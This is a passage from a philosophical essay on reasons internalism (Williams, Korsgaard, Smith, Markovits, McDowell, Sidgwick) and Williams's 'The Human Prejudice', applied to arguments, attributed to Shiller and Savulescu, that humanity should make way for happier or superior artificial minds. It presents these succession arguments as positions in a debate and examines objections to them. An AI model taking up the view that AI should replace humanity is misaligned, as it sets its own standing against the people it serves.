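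Williams, Scanlon and Manne all think that the husband is cruel, and neither Scanlon nor Williams calls him irrational. Parfit thinks that "cruel" is a much weaker criticism if the cruel person has no reason to stop, whereas Williams thinks that it is just as strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this disagreement to three claims that can't all be true: that a person's reasons depend on his desires, that an act is wrong for him only if he has a reason not to do it, and that some acts are wrong whatever he desires. If Williams gives up the second claim, he can still say that the husband acts wrongly. In *Externalism or Bust*, a Durham doctoral thesis, Stuart (2022) argues that internalism cannot produce moral reasons. Many philosophers regard this as a fatal objection, but Williams regarded it as a fact about morality.

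According to Robertson's *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, many externalists accept that a person has a reason to do something only if she can act for that reason, but they disagree with Williams about when she can. They count her as able if she could learn to, or if a better person in her position would, while Williams counts only what she could reach from her present S.

Parfit and Scanlon think that some facts about what counts in favour of a particular person's doing something don't depend on what she could come to care about by sound deliberation, and are more than facts about what it would be good for her to do. Williams thinks there are no such facts. The two sides could agree about everything in the husband's mind and everything he does to his wife, and still disagree about this. They could disagree in the same way about a woman who would never come to care about artificial minds.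 Even if there are such facts, it takes a further argument to show that the happiness of those minds counts in favour of her making way for them.

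## Can reason alone lead anyone to impartial concern?

Some philosophers agree with Williams that a reason must be able to move a rational person who has it, but think he underestimates what being rational involves. In their view, anyone who reasons well enough will come to care about certain things, whatever she cared about at first. If so, the woman who wants humanity to continue may have a reason to care about artificial minds even if Parfit and Scanlon are wrong about external reasons, because sound deliberation would lead her to care about them. Williams allowed for this possibility but didn't believe that there was any such line of reasoning.

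### Korsgaard on reasons that leave people cold

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguishes two doubts about reason as a guide to action. A content sceptic doubts that reason can tell anyone what to aim at. A motivational sceptic doubts that reason could get anyone to act without the help of a desire. Christine Korsgaard, one of the best-known modern defenders of Kant's ethics, argues that motivational scepticism has no force of its own:

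1. A consideration is a reason only if it can move people insofar as they are rational.
2. People are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop someone from taking even the obvious means to something she wants.
3. So the fact that a consideration leaves someone cold does not show that it is no reason for her.
4. To show that, a sceptic would have to show that a rational person need not respond to it, which is a claim about what reason demands.
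5. So doubts about whether reason can motivate people always rest on doubts about whether it demands anything.

A man with toothache may want the pain to stop, know that a dentist would stop it and have the afternoon free, but still not go. On Hume's account, either he doesn't really want the pain to stop or he wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may instead be failing to respond to a reason he recognises, which she calls true irrationality. If people can fail to respond to reasons that rest on their own desires, they could also fail to respond to reasons that don't.

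Korsgaard can therefore accept that deliberation starts from S. She asks why every rational being's S should not include a capacity to be moved by principles of pure reason. Williams can't rule this out by pointing to people who seem unmoved by such principles, because something may be interfering with their capacity.

In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell thinks Korsgaard leaves the main question unanswered, which is how reason can move someone to act without a desire. When someone fails to respond to a reason, Korsgaard looks for a cause, such as grief. When someone does respond, she thinks we need no special mechanism to explain it, just as we need none to explain why a rational person who follows a sound proof believes its conclusion. Russell answers that the two cases differ because acting on a reason moves a body, whereas believing a conclusion sets nothing in motion.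 Russell adds that Kant saw a fundamental problem here, but his solution relied on a distinction between the world of appearances and a reality behind it, which today's Kantians have mostly abandoned.

Korsgaard's remarks about means and ends suggest a reply. A creature could want water and work out that there is some behind a rock, yet feel no inclination to go there. People aren't like this, but the desire and the belief can't explain the difference, because the creature has both. So Humeans must also assume that people are disposed to respond rationally. But this disposition is plain in nearly everything people do, while it is much less clear that everyone can be moved by pure moral principles.

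Coleman's *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism* criticises Korsgaard's formula that reasons need to motivate only people who are appropriately rational. A Humean will say that the whole dispute is about what "appropriately" covers. Korsgaard could agree, since she wants to move the argument from motivation to content. She shows that Williams's requirement does not by itself limit what reason can demand. But the woman can accept this and still ask which demand of reason she is ignoring.

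### Smith on convergence

The philosopher Michael Smith proposed an answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and his paper "Internal Reasons" (1995). Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that Smith accepts most of Williams's account and adds one kind of deliberation to it.

1. People have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do.
2. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly.
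3. Deliberating correctly includes making one's desires as coherent and unified as possible, by fitting particular desires under more general ones and dropping those that don't fit.
4. Part of this task is to find a set of desires that other rational creatures doing the same would also arrive at.
5. So all fully rational creatures would want the same things done in the same circumstances.
6. So everyone has the same reasons in the same circumstances, whatever they happen to want.

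Suppose the woman loves her grandmother's songs and her home town, and hopes there will be people in the year 3000. When she considers what these have in common, she may find that she cares about traditions that one generation hands on to the next. She might then notice that artificial minds could hand on traditions too. Williams would agree that she could discover a reason in this way. Smith goes further, holding that a rational person must try to unify her desires and that everyone who succeeded would end up with the same ones.

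Hills accepts that people often generalise like this but denies that rationality requires it. Someone who likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse may conclude that she likes dogs, and so warm to Scottish terriers, which she would otherwise have disliked. If she doesn't, she has made no mistake, just as Europeans who had seen only white swans didn't have to conclude that all swans were white. Rationality doesn't require her to get rid of conflicting desires either. Contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but a man with five dollars who wants to give five to each of two charities has nothing to correct, and we wouldn't think better of him if he stopped caring about one of them.

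Smith could answer that some gaps in a person's concerns are suspicious. If someone wanted to feed every hungry child except those born on a Tuesday, we would expect her to explain the exception or give it up. But making an exception to a general concern is different from never forming that concern, and Smith needs to criticise both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith's claim about convergence as optimistic, and reports Richard Joyce's objection that the desires people end up with will depend on those they started with. Sharon Street's coherent Caligula is an extreme example. Smith replies in his book that the ordinary idea of a reason presupposes convergence, because we argue about what there is reason to do as though there were one right answer. If rational people would not converge, he thinks we should conclude that nobody has any reasons, not that each person has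 their own. This claim about the concept of a reason doesn't make convergence any more likely.

Even if everyone did converge, they might not become impartial. Fully rational people might all want each parent to put their own children first, and they would then agree but still be partial. They might also all want every kind of rational being to look after its own future. Smith's argument doesn't establish what rational people would want, so it gives the woman no particular ground to expect that she would end up wanting humanity to make way.

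### Markovits on the value of persons

Julia Markovits tries to show what rational people must value. In *Moral Reason* (2014) she defends internalism but rejects the principle Williams used to support it, that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if that person could act on it. Lord and Plunkett, in *Reasons internalism* (2017), follow Markovits in calling this principle, together with a related claim about fully rational agents, "the motivating intuition". The case of a pilot landing a damaged plane helps explain why Markovits rejects the principle. The passengers' lives are the pilot's reason to land well, but she may have to keep them out of her mind while landing.

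Markovits keeps the idea that a person's reasons depend on her ends, and on standards of procedural rationality. These standards concern how someone's ends fit together and don't say in advance which ends to have. She then develops an argument of Kant's that Korsgaard had revived. In outline:

1. A rational person regards her ends as worth pursuing, and not just as urges she happens to feel.
2. If internalism is true, her ends are not worth pursuing independently of what anyone values. They are worth pursuing because she values them.
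3. So she is committed to thinking that she matters herself, as a being who sets ends.
4. Other people set ends too, and only the fact that she is herself distinguishes her case from theirs.
5. It is procedurally irrational to rest one's ends on arbitrary distinctions.
6. So she is rationally committed to valuing everyone who sets ends.

Markovits uses internalism as a premise in an argument for universal moral reasons, although most philosophers regard it as a threat to them. Korsgaard claims even more for her own version, holding, according to Kerstein, that unless we take humanity to be valuable, we are committed to the view that we have no reason to do anything at all.

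Critics can object that a person might make her ends worth pursuing without having any special worth herself, just as a king can make someone a knight without being a knight. A Kantian can reply that we take the knighthood seriously only because we take the king's authority seriously. Likewise, someone who thought she didn't matter at all would have little reason to think that something mattered because she had chosen it.

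It is harder to answer an egoist who accepts everything up to the comparison with other people. He says that his valuing things makes them worth pursuing for him, and that other people's valuing things makes them worth pursuing for them. He draws no arbitrary distinction, because he allows everyone else to reason as he does. Markovits's frequent comparison of ends with beliefs suggests a reply. If an equally careful and well-informed person disagrees with me, I can't prefer my own belief just because it is mine, so perhaps I can't prefer my own ends for that reason either. But disagreement between beliefs is troubling because at most one of them is true, whereas if I want to climb mountains and you want to breed orchids, neither of us need be wrong.

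So Markovits has probably not shown that a consistent egoist reasons badly. The argument is stronger against people who already think persons matter, which includes nearly everyone who wants humanity to continue. If the woman values people because they love, plan and choose, she will find it hard to explain why an artificial being that did these things wouldn't matter. She could say she values people because they are human, but she would need to defend that.

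### McDowell on conversion

The South African-born philosopher John McDowell approaches the matter differently. He accepts that no line of reasoning may lead from someone's present concerns to an ethical reason, but he denies that this settles whether she has the reason. McDowell, in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), praises Williams for his subtle and flexible account of what internal reasons can draw on, and then attacks the next step. His argument is roughly this:

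1. If a person has an external reason, she would be motivated by it if she came to see the matter correctly.
2. Williams assumes that she would have to come to see it correctly by deliberating.
3. But people mostly learn to see what matters through their upbringing, which isn't a matter of reasoning from motives they already have.
4. An adult whose upbringing went wrong might need something like a conversion, which could change how she sees things without giving her an argument.
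5. She could still be seeing correctly afterwards, and what she then saw would have been a reason for her all along.

Suppose a man hears jazz as noise. No argument from his existing tastes would make him want to listen to it, but a friend takes him to a club every week for a year and he begins to hear what the musicians are doing. It is natural to say that he has discovered something worth listening to, though not by deduction. McDowell thinks that ethical reasons can be like this. He doesn't need to say that the man was irrational before he came to appreciate jazz, so he could accept that reason alone can't lead anyone to impartial concern and still hold that there is a reason for it.

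McDowell's model of someone who sees things correctly is Aristotle's *phronimos*, a person of ideal practical wisdom. Lord and Plunkett summarise his view as the claim that a person's reasons must be able to move an ideally virtuous version of that person. They note that philosophers call this view externalist in some contexts and internalist in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that such claims may be trivial, since we could define a virtuous person as someone who is moved by all her reasons.

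Williams replied in 1995, in the volume that contains McDowell's paper. He insisted that a claim about someone's reasons must be about that person in particular, and he argued that an ideally wise person may have different reasons from the rest of us. A temperate man can safely keep brandy in the house. Someone who knows he can't control his drinking has a reason not to, because he isn't temperate. So we can't find out what he has reason to do by asking what the temperate man would do.

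McDowell's defenders could treat the wise person as the drinker's adviser, as internalists can with the man who misjudges his loan. But Williams can then ask why the advice is a reason for someone it could never motivate.

The appeal to conversion also gives no way to tell which conversions to trust. The woman might welcome succession after a year in the company of artificial minds, but an advocate of succession might equally give up the idea after a year of helping to raise his grandchildren. People can be converted to a cult as well as to a love of jazz. McDowell thinks that we can judge these changes only from within some ethical outlook, because there is no neutral standpoint. He may well be right, but then an advocate can't use the mere possibility of converting her as evidence that she is missing something now.

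### What she would owe to an artificial person

If Korsgaard's or Markovits's argument succeeds after all, every rational person is committed to valuing every being who sets ends. Kant said the moral law holds for all rational beings, not just humans, so it would protect artificial persons if they existed. The woman could not enslave them or switch them off for convenience. She would have to take their plans into account, and if there were many of them, she might have to share land and energy that humans now have to themselves.

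It doesn't follow that she should help to create them. She would owe respect to persons who exist, and those who never exist have no claims for her to ignore. Kant similarly distinguishes ends that we should bring about from persons, who are ends that already exist and that we must not act against. Someone who takes promises seriously keeps the ones she has made, but this gives her no reason to make as many as possible. If anything, respect gives her a reason to be cautious about creating artificial persons, because once billions of them exist, everyone will have to honour their claims.

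A miserable person also has the same claim to Kantian respect as a joyful one. So even if artificial minds were much happier than humans, a Kantian would give them no higher standing, and therefore no claim to replace humans.

Respect doesn't forbid replacement either. If everyone freely chose to have no more children, as Shiller hopes, it is hard to say whom they would have failed to respect. But Kant also thought we have a duty to help other people pursue their ends, and many living people's ends include the continuation of humanity.

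A reason to consider artificial persons might also be weak. Lord and Plunkett distinguish weak rationalism, the view that every moral reason is a reason for anyone it applies to, from strong rationalism, the view that a decisive moral reason is also a decisive reason to act. An argument for weak rationalism would show that the woman has some reason to consider the interests of artificial persons, which is much less than a reason to give up the future of her species.

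### From equal concern to the greatest total

Someone who accepts that all persons matter equally has to accept several further claims before she reaches the replacement argument:

- What matters about persons is how much well-being their lives contain.
- Gains to some can make up for losses to others.
- The well-being of those who might exist counts as much as that of those who do.
- We should choose whatever produces the greatest total.

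One can be impartial and reject all of these. A doctor with two equally sick patients and a single dose of a drug treats them impartially if she tosses a coin. Impartiality doesn't require her to work out which of them will have the happier life. A philosopher who accepts the whole Kantian argument may still wonder whether we should promote the value of persons as well as respect it. Some have argued that we should, but they need a separate argument for that.

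According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams accepted everyday impartiality as one ethical consideration among others, with no single measure for comparing them. He objected to making impartiality the basis of all the others, as utilitarians do.

Henry Sidgwick tried to supply that basis in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought careful reflection reveals a few self-evident principles. One is that the good of any individual is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. Another is that a rational being should aim at good generally, not just a part of it. He inferred that each person ought to regard the good of others as much as their own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about. Sidgwick thought anyone who understands the principles can see that they are true, so he didn't derive impartial concern from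 what the agent already values, as Korsgaard and Markovits do.

Sidgwick found, however, that it also seemed reasonable for a person to put their own happiness first, and he could not show that egoism was mistaken. As Thomas Hurka explains in *Common Themes* (2014), Sidgwick saw this as a conflict between two ethical theories, where many philosophers today would see a conflict between morality and self-interest. Sidgwick called it the dualism of practical reason, and it troubled him because he believed the requirements of reason should not contradict each other.

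Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to resolve it in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that natural selection would have led our ancestors to favour themselves and their relatives whether or not this was justified, so the fact that egoism seems reasonable is poor evidence for it. Equal concern for strangers would have put those who felt it at a disadvantage, so selection would not have favoured it. They conclude that we probably grasp the principle of benevolence by reasoning, and that the evolutionary argument undermines egoism but not benevolence.

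Critics have answered that impartial concern may also have an evolutionary explanation, as an extension of sympathies that first served small groups. The argument works only by elimination. If it discredits egoism, it removes a rival to the principle of benevolence, but it gives no new reason to believe that principle to readers who never found it self-evident. Williams was one of them, and he thought the phrase "the point of view of the universe" absurd.

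The principle of benevolence also doesn't by itself determine how many individuals there should be. Sidgwick separately held that a population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, and he called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes from a utilitarian point of view. He wasn't comparing human beings with anything that might replace them. On Shiller's assumptions, the same calculation favours artificial minds, so a utilitarian who followed Sidgwick would have to recommend the refusal he condemned. That conclusion depends on Sidgwick's claim that adding happy lives makes the world better, which someone can reject while still giving everyone's good the same weight.

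## Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Williams argues that there is no "point of view of the universe" from which to judge humanity's future, though followers of Sidgwick ask people to adopt one. He also defends people who put human beings first against the charge of speciesism, a word coined around 1970 to suggest a likeness to racism and sexism.

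Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism", holds that we must give equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them. Hopster (2019) explains in *The Speciesism Debate* that this does not mean treating everyone alike. A starving dog and a starving child need different food, but on Singer's principle their hunger counts equally. Shiller extends the charge of speciesism to people who resist artificial successors, because he finds no justification for attachment to our species.

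### Important to whom?

Williams starts with the Renaissance, when writers celebrated the dignity of man and almost everyone assumed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Martin Luther thought human beings wretched and fallen, but he too believed that their condition was a central concern for God. Williams finds the same assumption in people who think that humanity counts for almost nothing in a vast universe, and he suspects Bertrand Russell of making it. He also recalls that the philosopher Frank Ramsey was less impressed by the size of the universe than some of his friends were.

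Williams thinks that our activities can be important or unimportant only from some creature's point of view, and that so far the only one available is ours. On his view, people who despair at our cosmic insignificance are judging human life by a standard that doesn't exist.

Williams can reply that favouring human beings only requires thinking them more important to us, not, as some critics say, more important than other creatures absolutely. A woman who has kept her grandmother's letters through four house moves doesn't believe that they are better written than other people's. Similarly, someone who wants there to be human beings in the year 3000 can consistently agree that artificial minds would be happier and cleverer than humans.

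A philosopher's course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise the good objection that critics of speciesism need not take a cosmic point of view either. People who judge that humans are no more important than other animals do so from a human point of view, just as Williams does when he favours humans. Williams could accept this, since he regards concern for animals as a human disposition. He would still object to critics who claim that something beyond all human concerns supports their judgement and condemns other people's.

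### "It's a human being"

The critics also say that a preference without a reason is only a prejudice. "Because he's white" is no reason to give a man a job, and they think "because she's human" is no better a reason to help someone.

Williams replies that few racists have offered a man's race as a complete reason. At first they just discriminated, and nobody they listened to asked them why. When people started to ask, racists and sexists claimed that black people and women were intellectually or morally weak. These claims at least looked relevant to jobs and votes, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped keep the system going.

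People who favour human beings, by contrast, say so openly, for instance when they talk about human rights, and they give "it's a human being" as a reason without a supporting theory. Human beings do differ spectacularly from other animals in language, culture and technology, but Williams asks what literature has to do with eating pigs and not people. We also use insecticides without believing that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects, whose variety he thinks is one of the marvels of evolution. Someone who answered that human culture is worth more than anything insects do would only be expressing her preference for humans again.

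Williams admits that treating "it's human" as a basic reason, one that needs no support, doesn't prove the preference for humans innocent. Critics can say that the preference goes so deep that we can't even invent reasons for it, or that we profess it shamelessly because no other creature on earth can ask us to justify it. Savulescu, in a 2010 essay about what we would owe to enhanced beings, adds that this difference from racism is an accident. Racists could have treated race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could have defended themselves with bad theories, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one.

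Savulescu is right that the difference in structure between racism and the preference for humans shows little by itself. A man who hired only white people without any theory about why would be just as prejudiced as one who had a theory. But Williams needs the comparison only to show that critics can't refute the preference for humans the way they refute racism, by exposing the falsehoods it rests on.

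Kagan's *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) also concludes that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. According to Hopster, Kagan argues that both sides rely on intuition. The speciesist finds it obvious that it matters whether a pain belongs to a human being, and Singer finds the line between creatures that can feel and things that can't just as obviously important. Hopster thinks that these intuitions deserve different weight, on much the same evolutionary grounds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer give for distrusting egoism. Psychologists have found that people with speciesist attitudes are also more likely to have racist, sexist and homophobic ones. François Jaquet argues that belief in human superiority comes from meat-eaters' discomfort about eating animals.

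This evidence gives people some reason to doubt that a human's pain is worse than the same pain in a pig. It is a weaker objection to Williams, who never says that our preference for humans reveals a truth about whose pain matters. But he can't ignore where the preference comes from, because he condemns racist beliefs partly for their origins. If a woman learned that she cared about humanity only because this made her more comfortable eating meat, she would have reason to reconsider. The wish for humanity to survive probably has other sources, since vegetarians have it too.

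### Persons instead of human beings

Singer thinks we should ask whether a creature is a person, meaning a being aware of itself as existing over time. A self-aware machine would qualify. We would also have to judge each individual separately, and a newborn baby or someone with severe dementia might not qualify, which Singer accepts.

Williams asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. Perhaps it is relevant because we value it and hate to see it frustrated, but we value human beings as well. Or perhaps it is simply better for the world to contain self-aware beings. Then we are appealing to absolute importance again, and supposing that our favourite qualities are, in Williams's phrase, "being cheered on by the universe". Singer gives neither answer. He thinks that persons deserve special attention because they can suffer in special ways, so Williams then asks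 how utilitarians understand suffering.

Savulescu tries to show that personhood is what we already care about. Williams had said that if we learn there are human beings in a burning building, we do all we can to rescue them without needing to know more. Savulescu replies that if they are permanently unconscious, it is far less obvious that we should. He also points out that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never wake. Grau answers that if practices reveal what we value, we have to look at all of them. He takes an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond: we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse has no capacities at all.

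Savulescu's other main charge, which Grau finds at least six times in his essay, is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and Savulescu sees no moral significance in either. He imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon. Few of us would mind much, so he infers that species can't be what matters to us.

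Grau instead concludes from the same story that we wouldn't mind because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human beings. Our everyday concept of a human being is older than genetics and includes feelings and values that a biologist's classification leaves out. Grau reports that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind. Patrone contrasts writers who judge new biotechnologies only by rights, duties, benefits and harms with writers who ask what it means to be human. She argues that the richer vocabulary of the second group lets us see that there is "nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist".

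Williams was relying on an ordinary understanding of kinds of animal when he said that a human being is an animal of our species, although the statement may seem to favour Savulescu's reading. He explains the idea with Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner would have a complaint if his host served him an omelette made from fertilised eggs. The eggs have a chicken's genes, but we would not ordinarily call them chicken.

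### An observer who takes on everything

Many utilitarians try to correct our partiality by asking us to imagine an ideal observer who knows everything and weighs all suffering equally. Roderick Firth's 1952 version is "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal", and other versions are benevolent. Williams thinks this observer resembles a slimmed-down God.

Williams first doubts that the observer's opinions determine what anyone should do. Suppose the observer reliably judges which states of affairs are better. Animals cause much of the suffering he sees by preying on one another, so if we had to act on his judgments, perhaps we ought to police nature and protect the gazelles from the lions. Utilitarians usually reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams suspects that this is a rationalisation, and that they really hold back because the whole idea seems crazy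 to them. The shopkeeper facing a better supermarket could raise the same doubt, as could someone told that artificial minds would make the world better.

For his second, more famous doubt, he asks what it would be like to take on, even for a few seconds, all the suffering that any creature is undergoing. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare. If we then let it guide our actions, we would annihilate the planet if we could, and any other planets with as much suffering. He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our sanity, not an accident or a prejudice.

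Singer and Savulescu reply that this refutes only negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. Singer says he has never been one. His observer would count pleasures and satisfactions too, and he thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect such an observer to destroy the world.

Grau defends Williams by comparing the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*. Alyosha's brother asks whether he would create a world in which everyone was happy in the end if doing so required torturing one small child, and Alyosha says no. Grau suggests that anyone who really felt all the world's suffering would react much as Alyosha does, and that also feeling all its pleasures would hardly console them. Grau acknowledges that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists.

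The utilitarian can answer that the ideal observer doesn't have to feel anything. He could count pains without having them, just as an epidemiologist can compare two vaccines without catching the disease. But the observer was supposed to show us where our own sympathy would lead if we stopped restricting it. If he only calculates, he no longer represents anybody's sympathy, and a person with partial concerns can ask why his totals should overrule those concerns.

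Williams's image of the annihilated planet has little force against the replacement argument. An observer who counted only suffering would prefer an empty planet to Shiller's utopia if a single mind in that utopia ever suffered. Shiller needs an observer who also counts happiness, as Singer's does.

### The visitors

Williams notes that no other animal can argue with us, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thought that the only question about women or black people was how men like him should treat them would already be prejudiced. If intelligent aliens arrived who had rules of their own and could communicate with us, how we should treat them would not be the only question either.

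Williams thinks that if aliens wanted to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we would simply defend ourselves. The choice would also be easy if they had come to help, in ways we could recognise as help. Films tend to make the choice easy by making hostile aliens slimy or metallic and friendly ones furry.

In the first of Williams's harder cases, the alien visitors are revolting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, but they are kind and want only to live closely with us. Some philosophers would remind us that kindness is morally significant and ugliness isn't. Williams then supposes that the visitors also want, without aggression, to make the world more disgusting by our standards, and that we can never get used to them.

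Williams next imagines visitors who are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much self-assertion by a species, or too much cultural independence, leads to conflict, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of our other peculiarities. He asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join them on principle, and not merely because we couldn't win.

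Human beings would disagree about this. Williams calls those who side with the aliens collaborators and expects utilitarians to be among them. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Stand up for human beings". They would resemble a people defending its culture against a stronger neighbour, except that intermarriage could never blur the line between the two sides. They would appeal to loyalty to their species, as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams's main point is that we already have this ethical concept and use it whenever we help someone just because they are human. We don't need to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

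The collaborators would need arguments that other people could understand, but these might appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Such principles might require only a non-aggression pact between humans and aliens. But if the two species had to live together, the principles might not require the aliens even to tolerate our peculiarities. The aliens may know from long experience that tolerating such peculiarities causes injustice. Williams says that on those assumptions the collaborators must be right.

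In the last stage, the aliens are still benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and they know a great deal about our history. They conclude that nobody can reform our prejudices, and that things in this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams claims that the collaborators might agree, but not that they would have to, or that such aliens would have to think this. If the collaborators were reluctant, he doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance was not, in their own terms, one more self-serving prejudice. The only question left then, it seems to him, is "Which side are you on?"

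Williams accepts that group loyalty is not always admirable. It often involves lies and violence, and he thinks opponents of speciesism are quite often right about particular ways in which we treat animals. He also notes that many people dislike such loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humanity dominates every other animal, but it would be the weaker party if it met far superior aliens. People who feel this way should therefore find loyalty to humanity more respectable when humanity is under threat than when humans are deciding which animals to eat.

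### Taking the side of what is right

Singer answered Williams in 2009. In the passage that Grau quotes, he says the right and courageous thing is to ignore our tribal instincts and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could conclude that only removing our species would avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he thinks we should accept the verdict.

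This is a frank answer, but a resister could give it too. She believes that standing by one's own people is often right, and she may think it is right here. Singer's reply works against her only if doing what is right means taking no side. The slogan about tribes doesn't establish that assumption, though Singer has since defended it. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016), a reply to critics of their joint book, defends what they call impartial rationalism.

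Singer also answers a question about preventing misery, whereas Shiller argues mostly from the extra happiness of artificial minds. Someone could accept extinction as the only escape from great injustice and still refuse to accept it for the sake of a happier world. Singer can't easily take that position, because his utilitarianism counts happiness as well as suffering.

Savulescu answers less directly, saying that a person may have grounds to resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality asks her to give way, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject. Williams asked whether someone who accepts only universal moral principles could use them to justify resistance, and Savulescu replies that she could set them aside. Most resisters would also not be acting purely out of self-interest, since they would be fighting partly for people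 not yet born. Savulescu also treats moral status as a matter of degree and accepts that smarter beings have more of a right to live. He concludes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". This is close to the thesis Shiller published several years later.

Savulescu later took a softer line. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine Williams's burning building with a benevolent extra-terrestrial in one room and a human being in the other. They think we must save the extra-terrestrial if the human is permanently unconscious. If the human is conscious and has the usual capacities, they find it at least plausible that we may save the human instead.

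To justify this, they need to show how it differs from saving a drowning man because he is white. They suggest that the difference lies in a shared history. Only human beings have taken part in the biological and cultural development of the capacities that set humans apart from other animals, and this may be a relationship worth valuing, as a family or a friendship is. They call the resulting reasons very weak, since these apply only after we have met our duties to all persons, human or not. They also admit that their account is a sketch and may turn out to be speciesism.

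It is odd to treat these reasons as so weak when Pugh and colleagues themselves say that a man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers. They therefore allow some relationships to outweigh an additional life. They could correctly reply that brothers are much closer than fellow human beings, but Williams's question is about the survival of the whole group. A person may feel differently about the end of her country than about the death of one distant compatriot.

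Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. In their example, we could build a finer pyramid, but only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. On Cohen's view, we might have sufficient reason not to build it. A family may likewise keep a shabby dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought that we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they have value of their own and because "they are us".

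Cohen's view gives the resister a defence that Williams doesn't offer. She can say that humanity is valuable and that a better replacement doesn't make up for its loss. But Cohen conceded that a large enough gain could justify replacing something, even if we should still regret the loss. An advocate of AI succession will say that the gain from artificial minds is large enough. Pugh and colleagues add that Cohen's attitude may be merely status quo bias.

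### How much depends on internalism

Savulescu objects that Williams's defence of the human prejudice rests on a disputable view of reasons. Like Parfit, Savulescu traces reasons to facts such as the badness of pain. He thinks we also have reason to value the capacities that make someone a person, and that Williams leaves this out. He warns that Williams's view sets no limits on what can count as a reason.

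Grau first replies that Savulescu oversimplifies Williams's theory by leaving out the ways deliberation can give people new concerns. Grau says Patrone defends Williams's account similarly and in more detail. More importantly, he argues that if external reasons exist, some could be reasons for humans to care about humanity. He doubts that anyone could show that a parent has an external reason to care about her child without showing how humans could have one to care about humanity. Savulescu doesn't argue for particular external reasons to value personhood. He mostly tries to show that we already care about it, which is the sort of evidence an internalist would look for.

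So proving externalism would not settle the dispute, and defenders of humanity can be externalists. How much Williams himself needs internalism is harder to say, because he doesn't mention it in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues against absolute importance there, and Grau thinks Williams probably counted external reasons among the remnants of that idea.

Cosmic importance and external reasons are separate ideas. Parfit can say that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony without supposing that agony has cosmic importance, so a person can believe in external reasons and reject cosmic importance. An internalist could also accept cosmic importance. She would think that humanity counts for little in the scheme of things, but that this gives no reason to anyone whom it could not move.

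Some of the essay's claims hold whatever we think about either question. People can put human beings first without claiming that humans matter more absolutely, just as a father can go to his own daughter without thinking her better than other girls. He could do this even if all children ranked equally on a cosmic scale. We also don't need a theory of reasons to see that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that people already use and understand.

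Williams argues that personhood has no better foundation than being human, but he needs more than the absence of a cosmic scale on which persons could rank higher. Savulescu can still say that a person's suffering gives everyone a reason to help, whatever they care about, and that someone's species gives nobody a reason. To resist this, Williams has to deny that people have reasons regardless of what they care about, which takes him back to internalism, or follow Grau and argue that species can provide such reasons too.

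Williams's closing question, "Which side are you on?", also depends on his view of reasons. It can be the only question left if there is no further fact about which side a person has most reason to join. Parfit or Scanlon would say that there is such a fact and that she could be wrong about it. If internalism is true, she can still deliberate about what she cares about most rather than just pick a side. But internalism doesn't favour the resisters, since a collaborator whose own concerns are impartial may have an internal reason to join the aliens.

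### Aliens and machines

Williams's aliens already exist when people have to decide how to treat them. They have lives and plans of their own, and in the gentler cases people would wrong them by refusing to have anything to do with them. Artificial minds will exist only if people build them, and those who decline to build them wrong no one. Human collaborators would also play a larger part in replacement by AI, because artificial successors would depend, at least at first, on the engineers who made them and the investors who paid for the work, whereas aliens would arrive whether or not any human took their side.

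The aliens' verdict on humanity also carries weight because they reached it independently, after long experience of running peaceful societies. An artificial mind that thought humanity should be replaced would have learned much of what it knew from human writing, and its developers would have shaped its values. If it had picked the idea up from people like Shiller, its agreement with him would add little support for his thesis. Designers can also choose how a machine looks and sounds, so its charm would be no better evidence of its intentions than the charm of furry aliens in a film is of theirs.

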